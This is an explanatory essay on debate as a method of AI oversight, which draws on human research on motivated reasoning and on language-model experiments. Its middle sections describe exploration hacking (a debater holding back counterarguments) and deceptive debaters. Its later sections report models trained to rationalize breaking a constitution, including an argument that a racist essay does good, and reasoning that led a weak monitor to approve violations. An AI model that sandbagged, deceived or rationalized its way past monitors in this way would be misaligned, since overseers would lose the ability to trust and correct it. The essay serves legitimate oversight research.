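# Can Stronger AI Debaters Reliably Expose Weaker Ones When Both Argue to Win?

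## What is debate-based oversight, and what does it take to expose a bad argument?

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI debaters argue over a question, and a judge who could not have settled it alone picks a winner. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Developers can use the verdict to check a single answer, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour behaviour that scores well. The method comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI.

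Debate-based oversight is meant to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the process by which chat models learn partly from people who rate their answers. RLHF works while raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they cannot, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk to alignment researchers, Bowman (2023) gave the example of asking a model for candidate drug molecules against a new disease. The model may well combine evidence better than any human could, but its suggestions are close to useless if nobody knows whether to trust them.

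Using a model as the rater doesn't remove the difficulty. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may naturally use the previous generation of a model to judge the next one, which would usually make the judge the weaker model. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of getting accurate training signals from a supervisor that is less capable than the system it supervises. In debate, a second model with a reason to disagree with the first is meant to supply the expertise the supervisor lacks.

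### The rules of the game

The 2018 version has five rules.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater doesn't think another statement will change the judge's mind. A judge who stopped as soon as the answer seemed obvious would have missed the passport problem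 or its solution.

The debaters in this exchange follow a single line of argument rather than listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. A debater that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent made several, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. A short exchange might therefore stand in for an argument far too large for the judge to read, an idea the paper supports with an analogy to complexity theory.

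Debate-based oversight depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others. The best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly if the claim holds, but the same training produces skilled liars if it fails. The researchers raise this worry themselves, and they also explain why an obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for acting honestly, makes things worse. Without an independent test of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent pair of lies and both be rewarded.

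Debaters are trained by self-play, in which copies of one model argue both sides, much as Go programs improved by playing against themselves. As the model improves, each side faces a harder opponent. After training, the model can skip the debate and give only its opening answer, which it has learned to choose by anticipating a hostile reply.

### Critics and consultants

Several recent experiments use an asymmetric form of debate in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic assesses it. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, the proposer solves a mathematics problem, the critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker judge model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times. The proposer's reward is *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so if six votes go to the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

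In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree or disagree with the proposer, and both can win. When the answer is correct, the critic can say so and still do well. A critic rewarded with 1 − *r*, by contrast, earns something only if the judge rejects the correct answer. This was still true when Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions.

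To find out whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. They usually use consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced, in which a single expert argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a deliberately dishonest, worst-case version of RLHF, and it makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). "Open" consultancy is a fairer test because the model argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

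### Advocates, believers and deceivers

Under the original rules, debaters pick their own answers, so nobody is forced to lie. Many experiments assign the sides instead. An audience member asked Bowman why debaters should not argue for what they believe, as scientists do in peer review. He replied that one can't assume a model picks the side its evidence best supports, and that a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, is the closer comparison. When sides are assigned, however, models tuned to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. To prevent this, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had to instruct their debaters to stick to a consistent line.

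A debater that defends a falsehood may only be following the experimenters' instructions. People can also defend falsehoods through motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants rather than by accuracy. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that wanting a conclusion biases how people search for, build and evaluate beliefs, but that they can reach it only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A better reasoner can presumably construct more such justifications, and so defend more conclusions.

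People are also poor at noticing their own bias. In three studies, Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, an asymmetry known as the "bias blind spot" (*The Bias Blind Spot*, 2002). Pronin attributes this partly to people looking inward for signs of bias and finding none, because bias tends to work outside awareness (*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, 2007).

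A debater may be an advocate, a believer or a deceiver, and all three can produce the same transcript. An advocate argues for a side because the rules assigned it. A believer has come to treat the side it earns reward for as true. A deceiver has the correct answer available but sets out to mislead the judge. "Belief" is a loose word for a language model, but a workable test is to ask the model the question directly, with no debate and no side to defend. A believer would repeat the answer it defended, while an advocate, or a deceiver that cooperates with the test, would give a different one. Kenton and colleagues (2024) use direct questioning this way to decide which answer a debater would choose for itself.

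The distinction matters because a remedy for one case can be useless in another. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they expect would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. That might work on a debater that is lying, but it would help much less with one that believes its false answer, since its activations may contain no sign that the model registers the answer as false.

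### Stronger than whom?

"A stronger debater" can refer to three different capability gaps, and experiments that vary one of them say little about the others.

Irving and colleagues worry most directly about a gap in ability between the two debaters, because a debater that far outmatches its opponent might get away with lies that the opponent cannot rebut. Self-play closes this gap, since both sides run on the same weights, but pairing an older model with a newer one reopens it. A developer might choose that pairing because it trusts the older model more, and the weaker debater would then have to look for flaws in the stronger one's work.

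Debates are needed because of the gap between the debaters and the judge, and researchers have produced this gap in different ways. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, so the gap was more in information than in ability. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and varied the judge, from human non-experts to a range of language models. The gap can also change during training. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 model began slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems but soon overtook it.

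Elasky and colleagues measure the gap between critic and judge by how well each can tell right answers from wrong ones, which is a different skill from solving the problem. A critic that solves more problems than the judge may still be no better at recognising a wrong solution, in which case it can do little to help the judge.

For the gap between debaters, much depends on which side the stronger one is on.

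| Case | What ability contributes | How exposure can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger debater is truthful | It finds flaws that the weaker side cannot hide | The judge does not follow the explanation |
| The stronger debater is untruthful | It builds a false case that is hard to attack | The weaker side misses the flaw, or loses the exchange about it |
| The debaters are equal | Neither has an edge, so the result depends on whether truth is easier to defend | Both miss the same flaw |

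Nothing in the rules puts the stronger debater in the first row.

### Four steps to exposure

For a bad argument to lose because it is bad, four things have to happen.

Opposed rewards are supposed to give each debater a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument, but they may not be enough. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain high-scoring moves during training so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it does not want humans to know about.

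To expose a bad argument, the opposing debater has to find its flaw. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can feasibly locate. Under the classic rules, a debater that can't name the error loses the point, even if it is confident that one exists.

After finding the flaw, the opponent must explain it in a form the judge can use, which is harder when debates must be kept short. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words because, in early runs without a cap, the critics became verbose and won almost every time. But the cap also kept critics from explaining subtle points properly.

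Finally, the judge has to accept the objection. Irving and colleagues note that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, so a correct objection to a popular falsehood may not persuade them. For model judges, Elasky and colleagues distinguish between treating a critique as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarise, and only a judge that verifies can tell a real flaw from an invented one.

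Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The debate then exposes a bad argument with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If stronger debaters replace these, the opponent might find every flaw, raising that step to 1.0. But the flaws are also subtler and the defence more persuasive, so suppose the judge credits only half of the valid objections. The probability of exposure falls to 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%, even though the opponent now finds every flaw. The judge would have to credit at least 81% of valid objections to keep it from falling below the original 66%.

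That calculation covers only wrong answers. A critic can also persuade the judge to reject a right answer with a spurious critique, one that names no real flaw, and a high catch rate means little without knowing how often this happens. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of 200 answers are wrong, and the critic gets the judge to reject 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 70 of the 100 right ones. Of the 150 rejected answers, 80 are wrong, which is 53%. Any given answer had a 50% chance of being wrong before the debate, so the supervisor learns almost nothing from a rejection.

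Of the two errors, Elasky and colleagues consider endorsing a wrong answer worse for training, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. That is reasonable when wrongful rejections are rare. But with the figures above, a right answer is rewarded 30% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so the model has little signal to learn from. And if the critic's reward is 1 − *r*, it gets the same reward for a rejection whether the flaw it pointed to was real or invented.

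## Does greater ability make people argue more one-sidedly and notice it less?

Kunda proposed that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it. If so, people who are good at justifying things should be able to believe more of what they want. In her example, someone who wants to think they will succeed academically searches their memory, finds more past successes than failures, and perhaps builds a small theory about why their personality suits academic work. They accept the conclusion once the case looks good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't realise that the search was one-sided, or that with a different wish they might have built an equally good case for the opposite conclusion.

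Extra thought can also reduce bias. Kunda reviewed experiments on people who wanted to be accurate and had no stake in any particular answer. Those who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. Careful thought occasionally made judgements worse, because people gave weight to irrelevant details that a hastier person would have ignored. So greater ability could reduce bias or increase it, depending on the person's goal.

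### The contingency-table experiment

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of the prediction. The researchers showed 1,111 US adults a small table of results from an invented study and asked what the results showed. For some participants the study was about a skin cream, and for others it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The numbers were the same in every version, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that the ban appeared to work in some versions and backfire in others.

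*Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures (the last column is added here):

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in 223 of 298 cities with gun control (75%) and in 107 of 128 without it (84%), so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and colleagues chose these numbers so that the two usual shortcuts would wrongly suggest that gun control goes with rising crime. One shortcut is to compare 223 with the 75 gun-control cities where crime did not rise, and the other is to compare 223 with 107. Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

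The researchers also measured numeracy, meaning both skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. As expected, more numerate people did better with the skin cream table. Three quarters of those in the top tenth in numeracy read it correctly, compared with only 57% for the gun ban table.

Politics accounted for much of the difference. The researchers used a regression model to compare people whose politics made the correct answer welcome with people whose politics made it unwelcome. The first group was 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly among people with low numeracy scores, and 45 points more likely among people with high scores.

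Skill didn't make anyone less accurate, but it widened the gap between the parties because it improved accuracy mainly when the correct answer was politically welcome. In those cases, highly numerate conservatives beat less numerate ones by 21 points, and highly numerate liberals beat less numerate ones by 32. When the correct answer was unwelcome, the advantages shrank to 3 and 11 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

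Kahan and colleagues suggest this happens because people stop thinking when they like the quick answer. When they don't like it, they look harder, and the numerate ones find the calculation that supports their side. The researchers consider this rational for the individual, in a sense, because one person's opinion about gun bans has no effect on crime, but that person can lose friends for holding the wrong one.

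The result was less certain than its fame suggests. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could plausibly have been as small as 4 points.

### What happened when others repeated it

Later experiments have mostly found the political bias but not its link to numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) reports the largest test described here. Kahan and a co-author had suggested that earlier replications failed because they used small convenience samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative US panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They registered their plan in advance, reused the original numbers, and added health care, illegal immigration, police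 accountability and taxation to the original topic of gun control.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate participants also did better, and numeracy helped almost equally with unwelcome and welcome answers (the estimated slopes were 0.110 and 0.111). On gun control, the original topic, the political gap was 19 points among participants below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, the reverse of the original pattern. That reversal wasn't statistically significant, and because participants were spread over five topics, only about 470 saw the gun-control version, but the result still makes the original pattern harder to believe.

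Stagnaro and colleagues also counted earlier attempts to reproduce the numeracy effect. One independent team had succeeded, using an Australian sample, while six papers had failed and three had mixed results. The count depends partly on interpretation, since Stagnaro and colleagues treat *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect. On either reading, the evidence no longer supports a general rule that numerate people are more politically biased. It also gives little support to the idea that numeracy removes the bias. In the 2023 data, more numerate people were more accurate but, across the five topics together, no less partisan.

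### Intelligence and myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to look for evidence, build arguments and rate arguments in favour of one's own side. *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (Stanovich and West, 2007) measured it in 1,484 university students without asking them to be fair or hinting that fairness was at issue. Students rated factual claims that bore on their own lives, such as claims about smoking or religious belief. Smokers and non-smokers rated the same claim differently, as did religious and non-religious students. Across eight such comparisons, the study found very little evidence that students of higher cognitive ability showed smaller gaps.

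Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed this and related work in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. But *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) cites earlier work by Stanovich and West which found that more able people are less biased when an experiment makes it obvious that an unbiased answer is wanted, usually by showing each participant both versions of a problem. More able people seem to be able to set their own views aside, but they don't reliably do so unless prompted.

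The studies most relevant to debate ask people to produce arguments. In *Everyday reasoning and the roots of intelligence*, Perkins, Farady and Bushey (1991) asked people at different stages of education to think through social issues and write down the reasons they thought of on both sides. People with higher IQs produced more reasons for their own side but no more for the other. This finding is probably the closest match in the psychological literature to the prediction drawn from Kunda.

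Toplak and Stanovich (2003) obtained a different result in *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task and amount of post-secondary education*. They explicitly asked 112 undergraduates for arguments for and against their own position on three issues. The students gave more arguments for their own side on all three, but the imbalance wasn't related to cognitive ability. It was smaller among students who had spent longer at university, even after the researchers accounted for ability and age. That could be an effect of education, or the more one-sided students may have been more likely to leave. High ability didn't produce balance in either study, but the results conflict on whether it produces extra imbalance, and one study with 112 students can't settle that.

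### Motive or prior belief?

All of these experiments face an objection that, according to Kunda, critics raised in the 1970s against every supposed case of motivated reasoning. People might reach flattering or partisan conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem more plausible, not because they want them to be true.

Some invented figures show how this could work in the table experiment. Suppose Anna is 80% confident that gun bans reduce crime, and she knows that she misreads tables like this one 30% of the time. On her first reading, the table seems to show that the ban increased crime. Either it does, and she read it correctly, or it doesn't, and she made a mistake. If she expects the data to reflect what bans really do, the probability that it does is

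(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38, or about 37%.

Anna should therefore suspect that she has misread the table, and she would give a partisan answer even though she only wants to be right. But if she misread only 5% of such tables, the same calculation gives about 83%, and she should trust her reading. On this account, more skilled readers should rely less on their prior beliefs, unless they also hold those beliefs more firmly.

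Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. In three studies, they measured participants' prior beliefs about the facts of an issue as well as their party identity. Party identity still affected reasoning, but no more strongly among the more sophisticated participants. Prior factual beliefs seemed to affect those participants more, which Anna's calculation would not predict unless sophisticated people also held their beliefs more confidently. When Stagnaro and colleagues made the same correction for prior beliefs, the political effect fell only slightly, from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points, but in this case it didn't grow with numeracy.

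Some motivated processing therefore seems to remain after the statistical correction, although the correction is only as good as the questions used to measure people's beliefs. An experimenter can do better by assigning sides at random, because then a person's side doesn't depend on what they believed beforehand.

### People who argue an assigned side

Organisers of debating competitions decide by lot which side each team will argue. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this random assignment in *Self-Persuasion*, a set of field experiments at international competitions. They asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion, paying for accurate answers, and about how strong they thought their side's position was. Debaters shifted towards the side they had drawn on both measures. The shifts were smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour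 of hearing the other side argue and despite a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy.

These experienced debaters knew their sides had been assigned at random, and they had argued for many positions they didn't hold. One might have expected this practice to teach them to separate the side they argued from what they believed.

Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, ran ten experiments with 3,104 participants. Giving people an incentive to advocate for someone was enough to change their beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment. Paying participants to form true beliefs did not prevent the change. Professional lawyers showed it too, despite training meant to stop advocacy from affecting their judgement.

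Neither project tested whether more intelligent advocates persuade themselves more, so neither confirms the prediction about ability. They do show that people who are expert at arguing can still persuade themselves. An advocate who argues an assigned side becomes, to some degree, a believer in it, so asking a human debater afterwards for their honest view would undo only some of the distortion.

### Noticing one's own bias

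In one of their three studies, Pronin, Lin and Ross asked students to rate themselves against their peers on various qualities. They then told the students who had rated themselves above average that most people do this, and asked whether the tendency might have affected their ratings. Only 24% agreed that it might have, while 63% said their ratings were objective and 13% thought they had been too modest.

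West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) then tested whether intelligence reduces the bias blind spot, in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*. They described classic biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, and asked participants how prone they and other people were to each. The participants included 482 undergraduates in the first of two studies. They typically showed a blind spot, rating others as more prone than themselves. It was no smaller in people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger. The same was true of people with thinking styles that might be expected to reduce it, such as a liking for effortful thought.

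If more able people really are less biased, then saying so is accurate and shouldn't count as a blind spot. To check this, participants also worked through problems that test for the biases. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases than people with one, so the blind spot was not simply an accurate report of better performance.

West and colleagues' result concerns how people rate themselves relative to others. They did not find that smart people are more susceptible to bias, and they pointed out that most biases in the literature are weaker in people of higher ability. The LessWrong post *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* criticizes a magazine article for presenting the result as evidence of greater susceptibility. Even the slight positive link between ability and the blind spot is not firm. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) built a questionnaire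 to measure the blind spot, described in *Bias Blind Spot*, and found it to be largely separate from intelligence. The safe conclusion is that ability doesn't reduce the blind spot.

### The case for letting biased people argue

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) draw a favorable conclusion about methods that rely on argument, even though the evidence so far looks bad for such methods. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people, not for working out the truth alone. A speaker needs reasons that will convince a listener who doesn't simply take their word, and the listener needs to tell good reasons from bad ones to avoid being manipulated.

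If that is right, much of what looks like a defect is an efficient division of labour. Someone who wants to persuade has no use for arguments against their own position, so it makes sense for them to look for supporting ones. It also makes sense for them to be lazy about it, because offering the first plausible reason and improving it once the other person objects is easier than anticipating every possible objection. When two people disagree, each looks for the arguments on one side, and both have a reason to examine what the other finds. Someone reasoning alone hears no objections, so the bias builds up unchecked.

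The theory therefore predicts that people will be careless with their own arguments and much more careful with other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The selective laziness of reasoning*. Participants solved short reasoning problems and explained each answer. In one, they were told that a shop sells apples and that none of the apples are organic, and had to say what follows about the shop's fruit (some of it isn't organic). They then saw answers and arguments attributed to other people who had disagreed with them, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers misreported the participant's earlier answer and presented the participant's actual answer and argument as someone else's.

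Some participants noticed that the argument was their own. Among those who didn't, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected what they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject the argument when it supported a wrong answer than when it supported a right one, so they weren't just being contrary. They could see what was wrong with the argument, but they hadn't looked for flaws when they wrote it.

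Group problem-solving also supports the theory. In Wason's selection task, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people pick the vowel and the even number, but only the vowel and the odd number could break the rule. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that 9% of students solved the task alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six after discussion.

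Ballarini and Sloman found something similar with a version of the contingency-table task. They gave 76 undergraduates, nearly all of them liberal, a series of data problems on topics such as gun control and police training. Half the students just answered the problems. The other half first saw written interpretations of the data, one of which used the correct method, and chose the best. Among the more numerate students, those who saw the interpretations got 68% of the problems right, against 43% for those who didn't. The difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome results fell from 25 points to 3. The numerate students were much less biased when choosing between reasons someone else had given than when producing their own answer.

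Seeing the correct argument helped only the students who could recognise it. The less numerate students' accuracy was 13% with the interpretations and 28% without. Their political gap also shrank, from 26 points to 11, but mainly because they now got nearly everything wrong.

This was a small study, with 55 students in the main analysis. About a third of the numerate students who saw the interpretations said they suspected the experiment was about bias, which may have put them on their guard. Ballarini and Sloman say their sample may have been too small to detect the numeracy effect they were trying to replicate. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the website of Kahan's research project, goes further and uses their paper as an example of how not to interpret a replication. But the comparison that matters here is between producing and choosing, and a larger study points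 the same way.

That study, *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), gave participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for Islamic extremism, then gave them the same table again with some help. In the first experiment, with 974 UK residents, the help was an explanation of how to do the calculation, and it reduced the political bias only slightly. In the second, the table included the percentages, and the bias fell substantially. Many people evidently wouldn't do the calculation needed to reach a conclusion they disliked, but accepted the conclusion once somebody else had done it for them, as an opponent in a debate can.

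This optimism may not carry over fully to a contest, for two reasons. Almost anyone can check the answer to the selection task once they hear the explanation, and the students in the groups had no reward for defending a wrong answer. A debater rewarded for winning has a reason to keep defending a wrong answer, such as the even-numbered card.

The other reason is that people examine arguments unevenly. The participants in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues thought the argument came from someone who disagreed with them. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger, accepted them with little scrutiny, and put their effort into finding fault with the others. The effect was clearest among students who held strong views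 and knew most about politics. Opponents look for flaws, so they are likely to find real ones, but they will also object to sound arguments.

### What ability improves

Ability seems to help people produce arguments, mostly for the side they are already on. Later studies have mostly failed to support the few results suggesting that more able people are also more one-sided. This question matters less for debaters, because the rules already require them to argue one side. An able debater will build a better case for a false answer than a weak one will, even if it is no more biased.

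Ability seems to help most with finding flaws in other people's arguments. In Ballarini and Sloman's experiment, the more numerate students could recognize the correct method when shown it, but the less numerate ones could not. However, most of this evidence comes from problems with a clear right answer, and we can learn little from it about whether able critics hold back when the argument they are attacking is correct.

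There is no comparable evidence that ability helps people find the flaws in their own arguments. Intelligence does not reduce the blind spot, legal training does not prevent self-persuasion, and experienced debaters drift towards the sides they are given, even when they know the assignment was random. In these experiments, the most effective remedy was making people think their argument was someone else's. If AI debaters resemble people in this respect, greater ability would not make a debater a good judge of its own case, and it would still need an opponent.

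## Do language models reason towards wanted conclusions and share blind spots?

The evidence from people favours giving every arguer an opponent, but it may not carry over to language models. Models may not bend their reasoning towards a wanted conclusion as people do. A debater's opponent is also often a copy of the same model, or another model trained on much the same text, so it may miss the same flaws the debater does.

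### Reasoning that follows the reward

The closest thing a language model has to a wish is probably a habit that training has rewarded. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, deliberately trained such habits into models and then told the models to act against them.

They used reinforcement learning to train five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. One version was rewarded for complying with harmful requests. The other four were each rewarded for always recommending one type of option: the safe gamble, the risky gamble, the immediate payoff or the delayed one. Each model wrote out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before answering. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so the training did not directly reward bad reasoning.

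Howe and Carroll then gave each model a "constitution", a list of principles that contradicted its habit, and told it to reason through them. As training went on, the models broke the constitution more often and increasingly twisted its principles to justify doing so. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would do some good because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to action against racism. Another model's constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, but it took an immediate payoff and wrote of the alternative, "I may not even need it in a year".

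This also happened when the requests weren't harmful. A model trained to prefer safe gambles and another trained to prefer risky ones each explained away a constitution that prescribed the opposite preference.

In the gamble and payoff settings, the prompt made rationalising easier because it asked the model to state its preferred answer before working through the principles. Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution. Compliance was higher on average, but it still fell during training in most settings.

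Howe and Carroll graded the reasoning with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model from Google, which scored each example from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also scored 50 examples by hand. The scores matched exactly in 27 cases and came within one point in 46. The two researchers had first tried Llama 3 8B itself as the grader, but disagreed with a large share of its verdicts.

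The experiment that bears most on debate used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B as a monitor to decide whether an answer complied with the constitution. Howe and Carroll ran the monitor twice on each example, once with the answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. They counted the violations that it caught from the answer alone but approved when given the reasoning. The count rose during training in all five settings. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the count stayed at or below 2 out of about 60 examples throughout training.

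The rise is hard to interpret precisely. Later models broke the constitution more often, so the monitor had more violations to miss, and the count would have risen even if the reasoning had become no more persuasive. The count also leaves out cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, and the two monitors differed in more than size, since Flash-Lite had its reasoning mode on. Still, some of the arguments clearly persuaded a weak monitor to approve what it had just rejected, even though no one had trained the model to persuade.

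A debater rewarded for winning is in a similar position, except that its goal is to persuade the judge. Its transcript could also be candid. Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text misreports how the model reached its answer. If a model's reasoning was slanted from the start, an accurate record of it can still mislead the reader, even though the model would believe what it argued.

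### Signs of rationalisation in the activations

A model's internal activations may show that it is rationalizing even if its text can't be trusted. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on three open models: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B.

Mirtaheri and Belkin asked models each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint might be an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked an option as correct, or an answer that the model had supposedly already given. Suppose a model answers C to the plain question and the hint points to A. If it then answers A, they label the case "motivated". If it still answers C, the case is "resistant". If it had answered A both times, the case would be "aligned", and the hint probably made no difference. Models switched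 to the hinted option most often when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer and asked them to explain it. They also switched more on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where they could work out the answer.

The written reasoning in a motivated case and an aligned case can look identical, because in both the model argues for A and concludes A. Mirtaheri and Belkin excluded the examples in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell the remaining cases apart. For comparison, they had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, classify the same cases by reading the full written reasoning.

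Probes that read the activations before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano with the full text. Probes that read them at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a narrow one for Llama. In a harder version of the early test, the probes had to pick out motivated cases from all the others, including those where the model later resisted. They scored between 65% and 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random other case, so guessing would score 50%. The probes are far from reliable, but their scores suggest that the outcome is often partly settled before the reasoning starts.

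On one benchmark, a probe on Qwen's activations could identify with 99% accuracy which option the hint had favoured at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell to near the guessing rate of 25% in the middle, then rose to 95% at the end. The hint seems to influence the model again as it approaches its answer, even when the written reasoning never mentions it.

"Motivated" may be too harsh for some of these cases. Switching to A when an expert says the answer is A can be sensible, just as a person can sensibly doubt a surprising reading of a table. But the model is wrong to present the answer as the product of its own reasoning.

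In a debate, probes that read a model's activations may reveal that something other than the question determined its answer, even when the model isn't lying in any ordinary sense. But these probes detect dependence on a hint, not falsehood, and some hints point to the right answer. They would be more useful to a judge when debaters choose their own answers, because when the rules assign the sides, everyone already knows why each debater argues its side. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested only explicit hints on multiple-choice questions, and they trained their probes on labelled examples of the same type.

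### Giving models human motives

The human experiments usually create a motive with a few sentences of instruction. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four studies of American political opinion on ten models from five developers, using the same instructions. The original studies had 8,558 human participants in total.

In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law and said how much they supported it. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, which was meant to make party loyalty matter more, and they moved towards their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The other three studies covered topics such as fracking, immigration and tax cuts, and varied factors such as how polarised the parties appeared.

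Pate and colleagues checked whether the experimental conditions that raised support among people also raised it among models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of results are in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the models and studies with enough data, tau ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and most values were statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave some models demographic profiles or asked them to explain their answers, the responses changed but didn't become humanlike.

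The models' opinions were also less closely related to their ratings of the arguments than people's were. In two of the studies, participants rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy. Among people, the correlation (tau) between support for the policy and the difference between the two ratings was 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. Among the models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. This could mean that the models' opinions were more independent of the arguments or that they were inconsistent, and either would be undesirable in a judge.

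Many models declined to give an opinion, and only three of the ten answered often enough to be compared in all four studies. The refusals were concentrated in particular conditions, so the missing answers may have distorted the remaining results.

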